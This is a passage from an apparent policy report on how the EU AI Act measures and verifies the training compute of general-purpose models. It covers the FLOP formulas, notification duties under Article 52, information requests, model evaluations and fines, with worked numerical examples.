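C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words into which software divides a text. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: about two in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four in the backward pass. A token counts toward D each time the model is trained on it. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

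The shortcut leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the model's context, the stretch of text it handles at once. A footnote in the guidelines treats this as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This appears to be a slip, since any large language model passes that test easily. The usual test uses the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters, and that width is typically in the thousands or tens of thousands. With a width of 16,000, a context of 8,000 tokens adds roughly 4% to the computation, but a context of a million tokens would multiply it several times. The shortcut is safe for ordinary pre-training on short contexts, but a provider that trains extensively on very long contexts should count the operations directly.

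The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Because many chips work faster at lower precision, H has to be the peak speed for the precision used.

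Take an invented dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. By architecture:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer trained it on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They reach the same total in 3.6 million seconds, which is 1,000 hours, or about 42 days:

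10,000 × (3.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP

Either way, the model is above the threshold.

### Why two matching totals do not verify a run

If a provider's two totals differ widely, at least one is wrong, perhaps because somebody used the wrong peak speed or left out a month of training. Erben and colleagues list several possible ways to verify a declared total, including checking that the two methods agree, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

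Agreement between the two methods is good evidence against careless mistakes but weak evidence against a false declaration, because the provider supplies every number in both formulas. If the developer in the example falsely declared 6 trillion tokens and 21 days, both methods would give about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. In a Euratom account, by contrast, the shipper and the receiver each supply their own figures.

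The two methods may not be independent. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based total by the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed. If a provider uses that figure as U in the hardware formula, it gets the architecture-based total back, and the match is circular. The examples in the Commission's annex don't show whether the methods agree, because each of the eight models is worked through with only one method. The two hardware-based examples also assume a utilisation of 50%.

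An honest provider can also get two different totals for the same training run. Developers often save memory by deleting intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. At most, this adds another forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. In the example, a counter on the chips would then show 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP, while the total under the guidelines would still be 1.44 × 10^25. An inspector would need to know about the recalculation before treating the gap as suspicious.

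An outside figure for any of the inputs would make the comparison much more informative, but the current rules don't require anyone to supply one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the EU's rules with those of other jurisdictions and concludes that all of them rely on self-reported compute, with no independent technical mechanism to verify it.

Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that gives the purpose, calculation and any estimates for each activity, and explains any omissions. The provider would still write the report, but a false total would be harder to sustain because the provider would have to invent consistent details for each of pre-training, fine-tuning and data generation. An auditor could also check a single item against invoices or logs without reconstructing the whole run.

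### What a margin of 30% does near the threshold

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower end of that range is below the threshold, but the provider must still notify because the estimate itself is above it.

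Because of the same margin, a provider can also miss that its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, although the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The example run, at 1.44 × 10^25, is just above this range. Estimates within the range are not rare, since many models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were just above the threshold.

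A wide margin makes sense before training, when the token count and utilisation are forecasts, and the Commission gives this as an example of why it allows 30%. The margin makes less sense once the run has finished and the provider has complete logs, but the guidelines keep it at 30%. The Commission also asks for the estimate to two significant figures, which is more precise than a 30% margin justifies.

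Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Unlike Euratom's operators, they do not have to separate random from systematic error, though the distinction would matter for compute too. If a company overestimates its utilisation by a tenth in every run, all its totals will be a tenth too high, and adding up more runs will not cancel the error.

### When another company modifies the model

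Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained, and treating each company as the provider of a new model would be impractical. The Commission therefore uses an indicative criterion under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

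The Commission set a relative limit because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A fixed limit would therefore have covered small changes to large models and excluded large changes to small ones.

A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. For very large originals, this substitute is much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the ordinary limit would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the substitute. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask the original provider for its total.

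When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a much lower limit for when further training matters. Using a published scaling law, they calculate that 14.4% more training compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement that clearly stands out from statistical noise. They round this up to 15% and add together the compute from several rounds of fine-tuning. By the same formula, a third more compute would reduce the error by about 4%. They designed their limit for a different purpose, to decide when fine-tuning should count towards the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, but the comparison suggests that a modification can measurably improve a model well before the modifier becomes a provider.

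The one-third criterion can also leave a model above the compute threshold without any company having to notify. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The cumulative total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is normally not a provider. The first company is responsible only for its own model, which is below the threshold. Unless the Commission departs from its criterion, neither has to notify. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies.

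### Reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. Developers of reasoning models use it heavily. Much of the computation can go into producing the attempts, which does not change any parameters. The guidelines do not mention attempts by name, but the model generates them as data for its own training, so the compute used to produce them should count under the rule on private synthetic data, even for attempts the developer discards.

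Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so the attempts require 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the selected tokens would miss more than half of the computation in this stage.

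The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the scoring model, because it is an auxiliary model, but the guidelines do not make clear whether the provider must count the compute used to run it. Under the general rule, the provider probably should, since the scores contribute to the trained model's capabilities.

The shortcut can overstate the compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its parameters. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP if P is the total number of parameters, but 4.5 × 10^24 if P includes only the active ones. The second figure is below the threshold and much closer to what the chips actually performed. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count could therefore overestimate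 the compute by a factor of twenty. The guidelines offer the shortcut only for dense models, and a provider with a mixture of experts should count the operations in a real pass or use the hardware-based method.

### Merged and distilled models

Developers can combine two trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation, but the provider must include the computation used to train the originals. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. The total is less clear if both models started from the same base model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then received 10^24 of further training. It is 7 × 10^24 if the base counts once and 1.2 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The guidelines do not specify which count to use. Counting the base once is more sensible, since the developer trained it only once.

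The same rule covers model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a smaller trained model and continues training. Before the guidelines appeared, Pistillo and Villalobos thought the Act's word "cumulative" probably brought the smaller model's compute into the total. The guidelines confirm this by including the compute used to produce any existing parameters that the provider builds on. They do not adjust for the efficiency of the technique, which can save between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to reach a given performance, according to estimates that Pistillo and Villalobos collected.

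For a distilled model, the European Commission's (2025) April consultation draft counted the compute used to train the parent model, usually called the teacher, according to Casper and colleagues. The final text exempts that compute, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. The provider must still count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if the public cannot access them. A teacher with a trillion parameters that generates a trillion tokens would add about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but training the teacher might have taken fifty times as much.

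Casper and colleagues consider the treatment of distillation decisive, and doubt that accounting standards can be very effective if they leave out the teacher model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by up to about ten times. They suggest that a regulator could either apply the full duties to any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for models trained in this way.

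If the teacher's compute counted in full, the total for a tiny model that learned from a few outputs of a frontier model would include all of the frontier model's compute. A developer that pays to use another company's model also often cannot find out how much compute went into it. The lower threshold avoids these problems, but setting it requires an estimate of how much compute distillation saves, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure those savings. The Commission's exemption is easy to apply, but under it a distilled model's total can be correct and still be a poor measure of the computation on which the model's capabilities depend.

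Pistillo and Villalobos would also add some of the computation a model uses to answer each request, which the guidelines do not include. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, although they expect the expense to limit how often developers do this.

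## The notification: what is filed, what is published and which runs never appear

Suppose the company planning the invented model from the previous section, with 200 billion parameters and an estimated 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, wants to sell access to it in the EU. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out when the company must notify the Commission, what it may argue and what the Commission may decide.

### When the two weeks begin

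The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to give notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the company knows that it will. The company normally knows in advance, because it has to reserve chips before a large run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of that part of the preamble, explains that early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new models and start talking to their providers. Early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because the rules may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

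The European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the company finishes its estimate on 1 March and starts training the next day, it has until 15 March to notify. By then 13 of the planned 42 days of training will have passed, so the Commission may learn of a run when nearly a third of it is over. Article 52 does not require the company to wait for a reply at any stage. Under Euratom rules, nuclear operators must send the complete description of a plant at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

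It is harder to say when a company "knows". Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A developer might have three competing plans for the same chips and choose between them a week before training starts. It probably does not have to report all three, but it cannot wait until it is certain.

A company whose first estimate is below the threshold may still have to notify later. If it planned a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the two-week notification period starts with that decision, even if the run will not pass 10^25 FLOP for another month.

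### What the notification contains

Under the Act, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission specifically mentions the estimated compute and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. In the example, the company would report 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, explain that it multiplied the parameters by the tokens and by six, and give the values it used. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents.

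The company does not have to say where the chips are, who owns them or what they were used for before and after the run. If it used the hardware-based method, its description would presumably give the number of chips and the hours of use, but under the architecture-based method it would not have to mention chips. The notification would not identify the data centre, so the AI Office could not ask the operator to confirm the figure.

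The figure is also usually a forecast, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines on notification require a second filing with the measured total. If the company later doubled its training tokens, the compute would rise to about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the notification would still list 1.4 × 10^25. Euratom avoids this problem by requiring monthly reports.

The Commission asks for the amount of compute that triggered the duty to notify. For a company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model, this appears to be the compute used for the modification alone. That would let the AI Office add the modifier's figure to the original provider's without counting the original run twice.

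### The provider's case against classification

Along with its notification, the company can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission says the evidence should include the model's actual or expected capabilities, for example benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling analyses. It also strongly advises the company to add other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, training techniques, data processing and expected tool use.

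As a result, the AI Office may receive its most detailed filings about models that are arguably behind the frontier. The notification for an undisputed frontier model can consist of a compute figure and the method used to calculate it.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The company in the example would have a reasonable argument, since its 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a thirtieth of Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for Grok-3. It would still need evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and modest compute alone might not be enough, given how much later training can add. A promise of good safeguards would not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

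If the Commission intends to reject a company's arguments, it must send the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the duties for systemic-risk models apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and the company's arguments do not suspend them.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

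This procedure partly corrects for a threshold that has not changed since the Act became law. A company with a model well behind the frontier can avoid the heavier duties, and the Commission still has a record of the training run. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also spare such companies those duties, but the Commission would lose the record. However, the AI Office has to examine each case individually, which is a lot of work if tens of models cross the threshold within months.

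### Models that the Commission designates

If the company never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it finds out. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the threshold, and the company risks a fine. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because it considers the model equivalent to the most advanced ones, the duties start only when the company learns of the designation.

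The scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission had also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel through which companies that build on general-purpose models can report their suppliers. Experts and customers can test a released model and consider whether its performance suggests that the provider should have filed a notification. They are unlikely to know about an unannounced training run, so the Commission would depend mostly on employees to report those.

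A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can try again after another six months. A provider that notified a model because of its compute can argue against the classification in its notification, but Article 52 mentions no later review. On a literal reading, a frontier model of 2025 could still be in the systemic-risk class in 2030, long after models trained with less compute had overtaken it, unless the Commission raised the threshold.

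### What else providers write down, and who sees it

Providers also keep technical documentation under Annex XI of the Act, which covers training compute, training time and energy consumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists the model's architecture, training process and data. These records would be more useful for compute accounting than the notification because the provider has to update them throughout the model's life, but the AI Office sees them only if it asks.

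The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, drafted by independent experts. Most companies behind the most advanced models have signed it. It provides a standard Model Documentation Form for meeting the documentation duty, which signatories should keep for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For systemic-risk models, the code's safety and security chapter adds a framework that describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a report on each model.

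| Document | Recipient | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Notification with estimated compute | AI Office | Unasked, within two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework and Model Report | AI Office | Unasked, from signatories of the code |
| Explanation of how a company outside the code will comply | AI Office | Unasked, under the Commission's guidelines |
| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unasked, without undue delay |
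| Technical documentation, including compute and energy | AI Office | Only on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Unasked |
| Summary of the training content | The public | The provider publishes it |

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). These reports concern harm and the measures taken in response, so they would add little to an account of computing.

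The code also limits what the AI Office can collect through the form. In the transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) states that each request will give its legal basis and purpose, and will cover only items "strictly necessary" for the task. A yearly request for every provider's compute and energy figures, made only to keep a complete account, might not pass that test. If the AI Office did obtain an energy figure, it could use it as a rough check on the declared compute, but only if the company had read the figure from a meter rather than calculated it from the compute.

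Some companies have been slow to disclose even what they must publish. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary and had not taken part in its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests are not evidence that these companies failed to notify the Commission of their models, and many may have no model above the threshold. Only the Commission can tell whether a company has notified, although anyone can see when a summary is missing.

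### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission's public pages about the Act contain neither such a list nor a count of notifications. The closest statement is in the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which says that the AI Office has "received information" and held talks with providers since 2025. In July 2026 the Commission published a different list, which The Brussels Times describes as naming more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on the transparency of AI-generated content.

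The Commission has not explained why it has not published a list. Article 52(6) sets no date for the first one, and companies may have objected that an entry would reveal commercial plans. The list might also be short for now, because nearly all the models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count were on the market before 2 August 2025 and their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Without a published number, outsiders cannot tell whether the list is short or the Commission is withholding a long one.

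Even a complete list would differ from a register of notified training runs. It would leave out models that providers had told the Commission about but not yet trained past the threshold, and models whose providers had successfully contested the classification. It would include models that the Commission had designated, even if nobody had notified them. The Act does not require the list to state how much compute any model used.

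The list would still help outsiders check the notifications. Researchers could compare it with Epoch AI's database and ask why a model was missing, and an employee who knew of a large run could see whether the company had reported the resulting model. Euratom needs this kind of public scrutiny less because its inspectors check the operators' books on site.

### Models and computing outside the record

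The duty to notify depends on the market in which a company offers its model, regardless of where the chips are. A company that trains a model in Finland and sells it only in Asia does not have to notify, but a company that trains one in Texas for customers in France does. Euratom's accounts, in contrast, cover civil nuclear material in the member states wherever the final product goes.

A developer outside the EU can also exclude the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company could then have to report the compute of a run it did not plan or observe, perhaps months after the run ended.

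A model stays out of the record while it is used only for research. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the duty to notify already applies during development, but only if the provider intends to market the model. Whether a run appears in the record thus depends on the company's plans, which can change and which outsiders cannot easily verify. A company could train a very large model as an experiment, decide a year later to sell it, and notify the Commission only then.

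The rules are less clear for models that only a company's own staff use. According to European Commission answers written before the guidelines, a provider that puts its own model into service within its own system is normally placing it on the market. The answers exempt purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. This suggests that a company should notify a model above the threshold even if only its own staff use it, though presumably only if some of those staff are in the EU. The later guidelines give a narrower example of internal use, covering only processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

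This uncertainty matters for distillation. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it on its own premises in the United States, and uses it to help train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that it sells in Europe. Because the teacher's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, the company might notify neither model. The Commission could respond that the company had placed the teacher on the market because it was essential for providing a product to third parties. The guidelines do not discuss such a case, and the company could plausibly argue that it had used the teacher only for research.

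Other large runs do not appear in the record because of what they produce. A model that only transcribes speech, sharpens images or simulates the weather is not a general-purpose model, however much computation its training takes. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company can use a large total amount of training compute without filing a notification. Twenty separate models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twelve times as much as the model in the example. If they are general-purpose models, the AI Office can request documentation for each one unless an open-source exemption applies. But nobody has to tell the office that the twenty runs took place.

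The notification also leaves out the computation that a provider uses to run its models for customers. If the 10,000 chips in the example worked all year at the same 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the notified training run would account for about 11% of that. The AI Office could not tell from the notification whether the other 89% was used to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train another model that the company never intended to sell in the EU.

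## Information requests, model evaluations and fines

Suppose the company with the 200-billion-parameter model sells it in the EU without notifying the Commission. It trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, but its documentation says 6 trillion, which halves the declared compute to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The AI Office notices that the model performs about as well as some models above the threshold and suspects that the company should have notified the Commission. It can first talk to the company and, if that fails, use its formal powers.

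### Talks and requests for information

The AI Office would normally begin with a technical compliance dialogue, the European Commission's preferred first step. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the office requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The office can skip this dialogue in any of these cases and make a formal demand. The Act's article on fines does not specifically mention companies that refuse to talk or give false answers during talks. The company in the example could simply repeat its figure of 6 trillion tokens.

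A false answer is riskier once the request is formal. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, which includes training compute and energy consumption, and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Because the duty to notify is part of the Act, the AI Office should be able to ask for training logs, the number of chips and hours of use, and invoices from whoever rented out the chips. These records would be more useful for compute accounting than the documentation, which contains only the provider's own total.

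An invoice is especially useful because another company issued it. The provider could forge one, but the company that rented out the chips would still have the original. The forgery would also have to match the provider's bank records and published accounts.

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement before sending one, so it could put the same questions to every provider. However, any additional information it requests must be necessary for assessing compliance. The AI Office could probably justify asking how a provider calculated the compute for a model. It would find it harder to justify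 demanding a list of everything the company's chips did that year, because the Act does not limit a company's total computing.

### Whether a cloud company or chip seller has to answer

Only the provider or its representative has to answer a request under Article 91. A lawyer may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong. The articles on model evaluation, corrective measures and fines also apply only to providers. If the AI Office wrote to a cloud company, data-centre operator or chip seller about a customer's training run, the company could therefore decline to answer, and the Commission could not fine it under these powers.

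Some companies both develop models and rent out chips. The AI Office can ask such a company about the computing used for its own models, including any done in its own data centres. But Article 91 covers the compliance of "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the office could not use the company's status as a provider to find out what a customer had trained on rented chips.

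The Act reaches more companies when the AI Office supervises AI systems rather than models. The Omnibus added a provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, that lets the office demand information from "operators". Operators include providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use a system), authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Companies that only rent out computing are still not on the list.

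The AI Office can still accept information that outsiders volunteer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, anyone who volunteers documents for a case agrees that the Commission may give the accused provider access to them, subject to the regulation's confidentiality rules. A cloud company that reported a customer would therefore risk losing that customer and perhaps being sued for breach of contract.

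Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission about its provider. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel as a way to report infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so a missing notification falls outside that description, though the AI Office could presumably still follow up a tip about one.

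A company that has trained a large model but not placed it on the EU market could also refuse to answer, arguing that it is not a provider. The Commission might reply that the duty to notify begins during development if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. But to make that argument, the Commission would need evidence of those plans, which is the kind of information it would be requesting.

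### Examining the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models on two grounds. The office may evaluate any such model to assess the provider's compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Before either type of evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Since the company in the example denies that its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the office would have to request information before evaluating the model, unless the Commission first designated it as a systemic-risk model.

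Article 92 provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation explains how far access can extend beyond APIs. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The enforcement powers had taken effect eight days earlier.

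Under the final regulation, the European Commission can demand these kinds of access:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
- model weights, the parameter values that training produced
- the infrastructure used for hosting the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is running.

The access may extend to everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission does not have to request any of this access. If it does, it must choose access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation and set out the technical means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. The provider must then remove technical or other obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation.

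The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. These requirements let evaluators run their tests in reasonable time and do not concern training compute. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity so that the provider cannot follow the tests.

### What the access would show about training compute

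The implementing regulation does not mention training compute or the machines used for training. "Hosting" normally means storing a finished model and running it for users, which needs far less hardware than training. The model in the example took 10,000 chips to train, but at a common precision of two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 400 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A busy provider would run many copies, but even a full inspection of those servers would not show how long the 10,000 chips were used to train the model, and those chips might be training another model by then.

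The weights are more helpful because evaluators can count the parameters. With 200 billion parameters, each training token takes about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens. Evaluators would still need the number of training tokens, which the weights don't record. They could estimate the compute from the model's performance, but Epoch AI's estimates of this kind were typically off by about a factor of two, as much as the company's understatement. The result could therefore support further questions but could not prove a false declaration.

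Source code might show whether the declared token count is correct, if it includes the code used for training. Suppose a settings file specifies 750,000 training steps of 16 million tokens each. The total is 12 trillion tokens, twice the declared number. But Article 92 does not specify whether "source code" includes training code, and a dishonest provider could edit the file before handing it over.

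The Commission could argue for broader access because its list is open-ended, employees can often see training logs and cluster records, and evaluations are partly meant to assess compliance with the Act, including the duty to notify. The provider could reply that the regulation grants access to the elements of a model and that a training cluster is not one of them, which fits the wording better. If the cluster belongs to a cloud company, the provider also cannot promise more access than its cloud contract allows, although it might be liable for failing to obtain enough.

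Under one procedural article, when a provider shares information with the Commission in real time or nearly so, the Commission determines the method and duration. In principle, this could include a feed of chip use during a training run, but the article only governs how such information is sent and does not oblige a provider to supply it.

The AI Office would learn more about training compute by requesting logs and invoices under Article 91 than by evaluating the model. It could use an evaluation to check parts of the provider's answer, such as the number of parameters. This would expose some false compute totals, but not one that is wrong only because the provider misstated the number of training tokens.

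### Orders and removal from the market

If the AI Office concludes that a provider broke the rules or that its model is dangerous, *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measures. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which covers authorised representatives for providers from outside the EU. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

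The first kind of measure does not cover Article 52, so it gives the Commission no express power to order a late notification. The Commission can itself designate the model instead, and fine the company for the infringement. Designation would settle the model's legal status, but the AI Office would still have to request the compute figure that an accurate notification would have contained.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation without a finding that it broke the rules. The commitments could include regular reports of measured training compute if the provider offered them as part of its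 measures against systemic risk. They would not entitle the Commission to demand the same reports from the provider's competitors.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests protected by the Act. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Act's articles on evaluations and fines authorise the Commission to adopt detailed procedures and safeguards but do not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already gives it the power to restrict a model.

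Withdrawal from the EU would be costly for a company that sells access to its model over the internet. It would have less effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since the provider cannot retrieve their copies. In either case, the company keeps its chips and can continue training models to sell elsewhere, whereas an operator under Euratom's heaviest sanction loses its nuclear material.

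### Fines and the right to be heard

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for any of the following, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- denying access for an evaluation.

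The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros, for refusing information or access, but the consolidated text of Article 101 applies the higher maximum to all four grounds for a fine.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Above that, the percentage determines the maximum fine. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than 9 billion euros. A start-up with a turnover of 50 million euros could face up to 15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Even that might be less than the start-up spent on training, since a run above 10^25 FLOP can cost tens of millions of dollars. If the model were worth much more than the fine, a fine alone might not deter the company from hiding the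 run.

The requirement of intent or negligence protects an honest provider whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so it would struggle to prove negligence against a company that had followed its guidelines and ended up slightly above the threshold. The company in the example has no such defence, because it knew it had trained on twice as many tokens as it declared.

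Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents. It can also ask to see the file, but only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the confidential documents in full. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

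Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. These rights apply to providers, even though the heading of Article 94 refers to "economic operators".

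The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the five years start on the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. Time spent in court does not count. A company that never notifies the Commission of a model is arguably committing a continuing infringement, so it could not escape a fine just by waiting five years after training.

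### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

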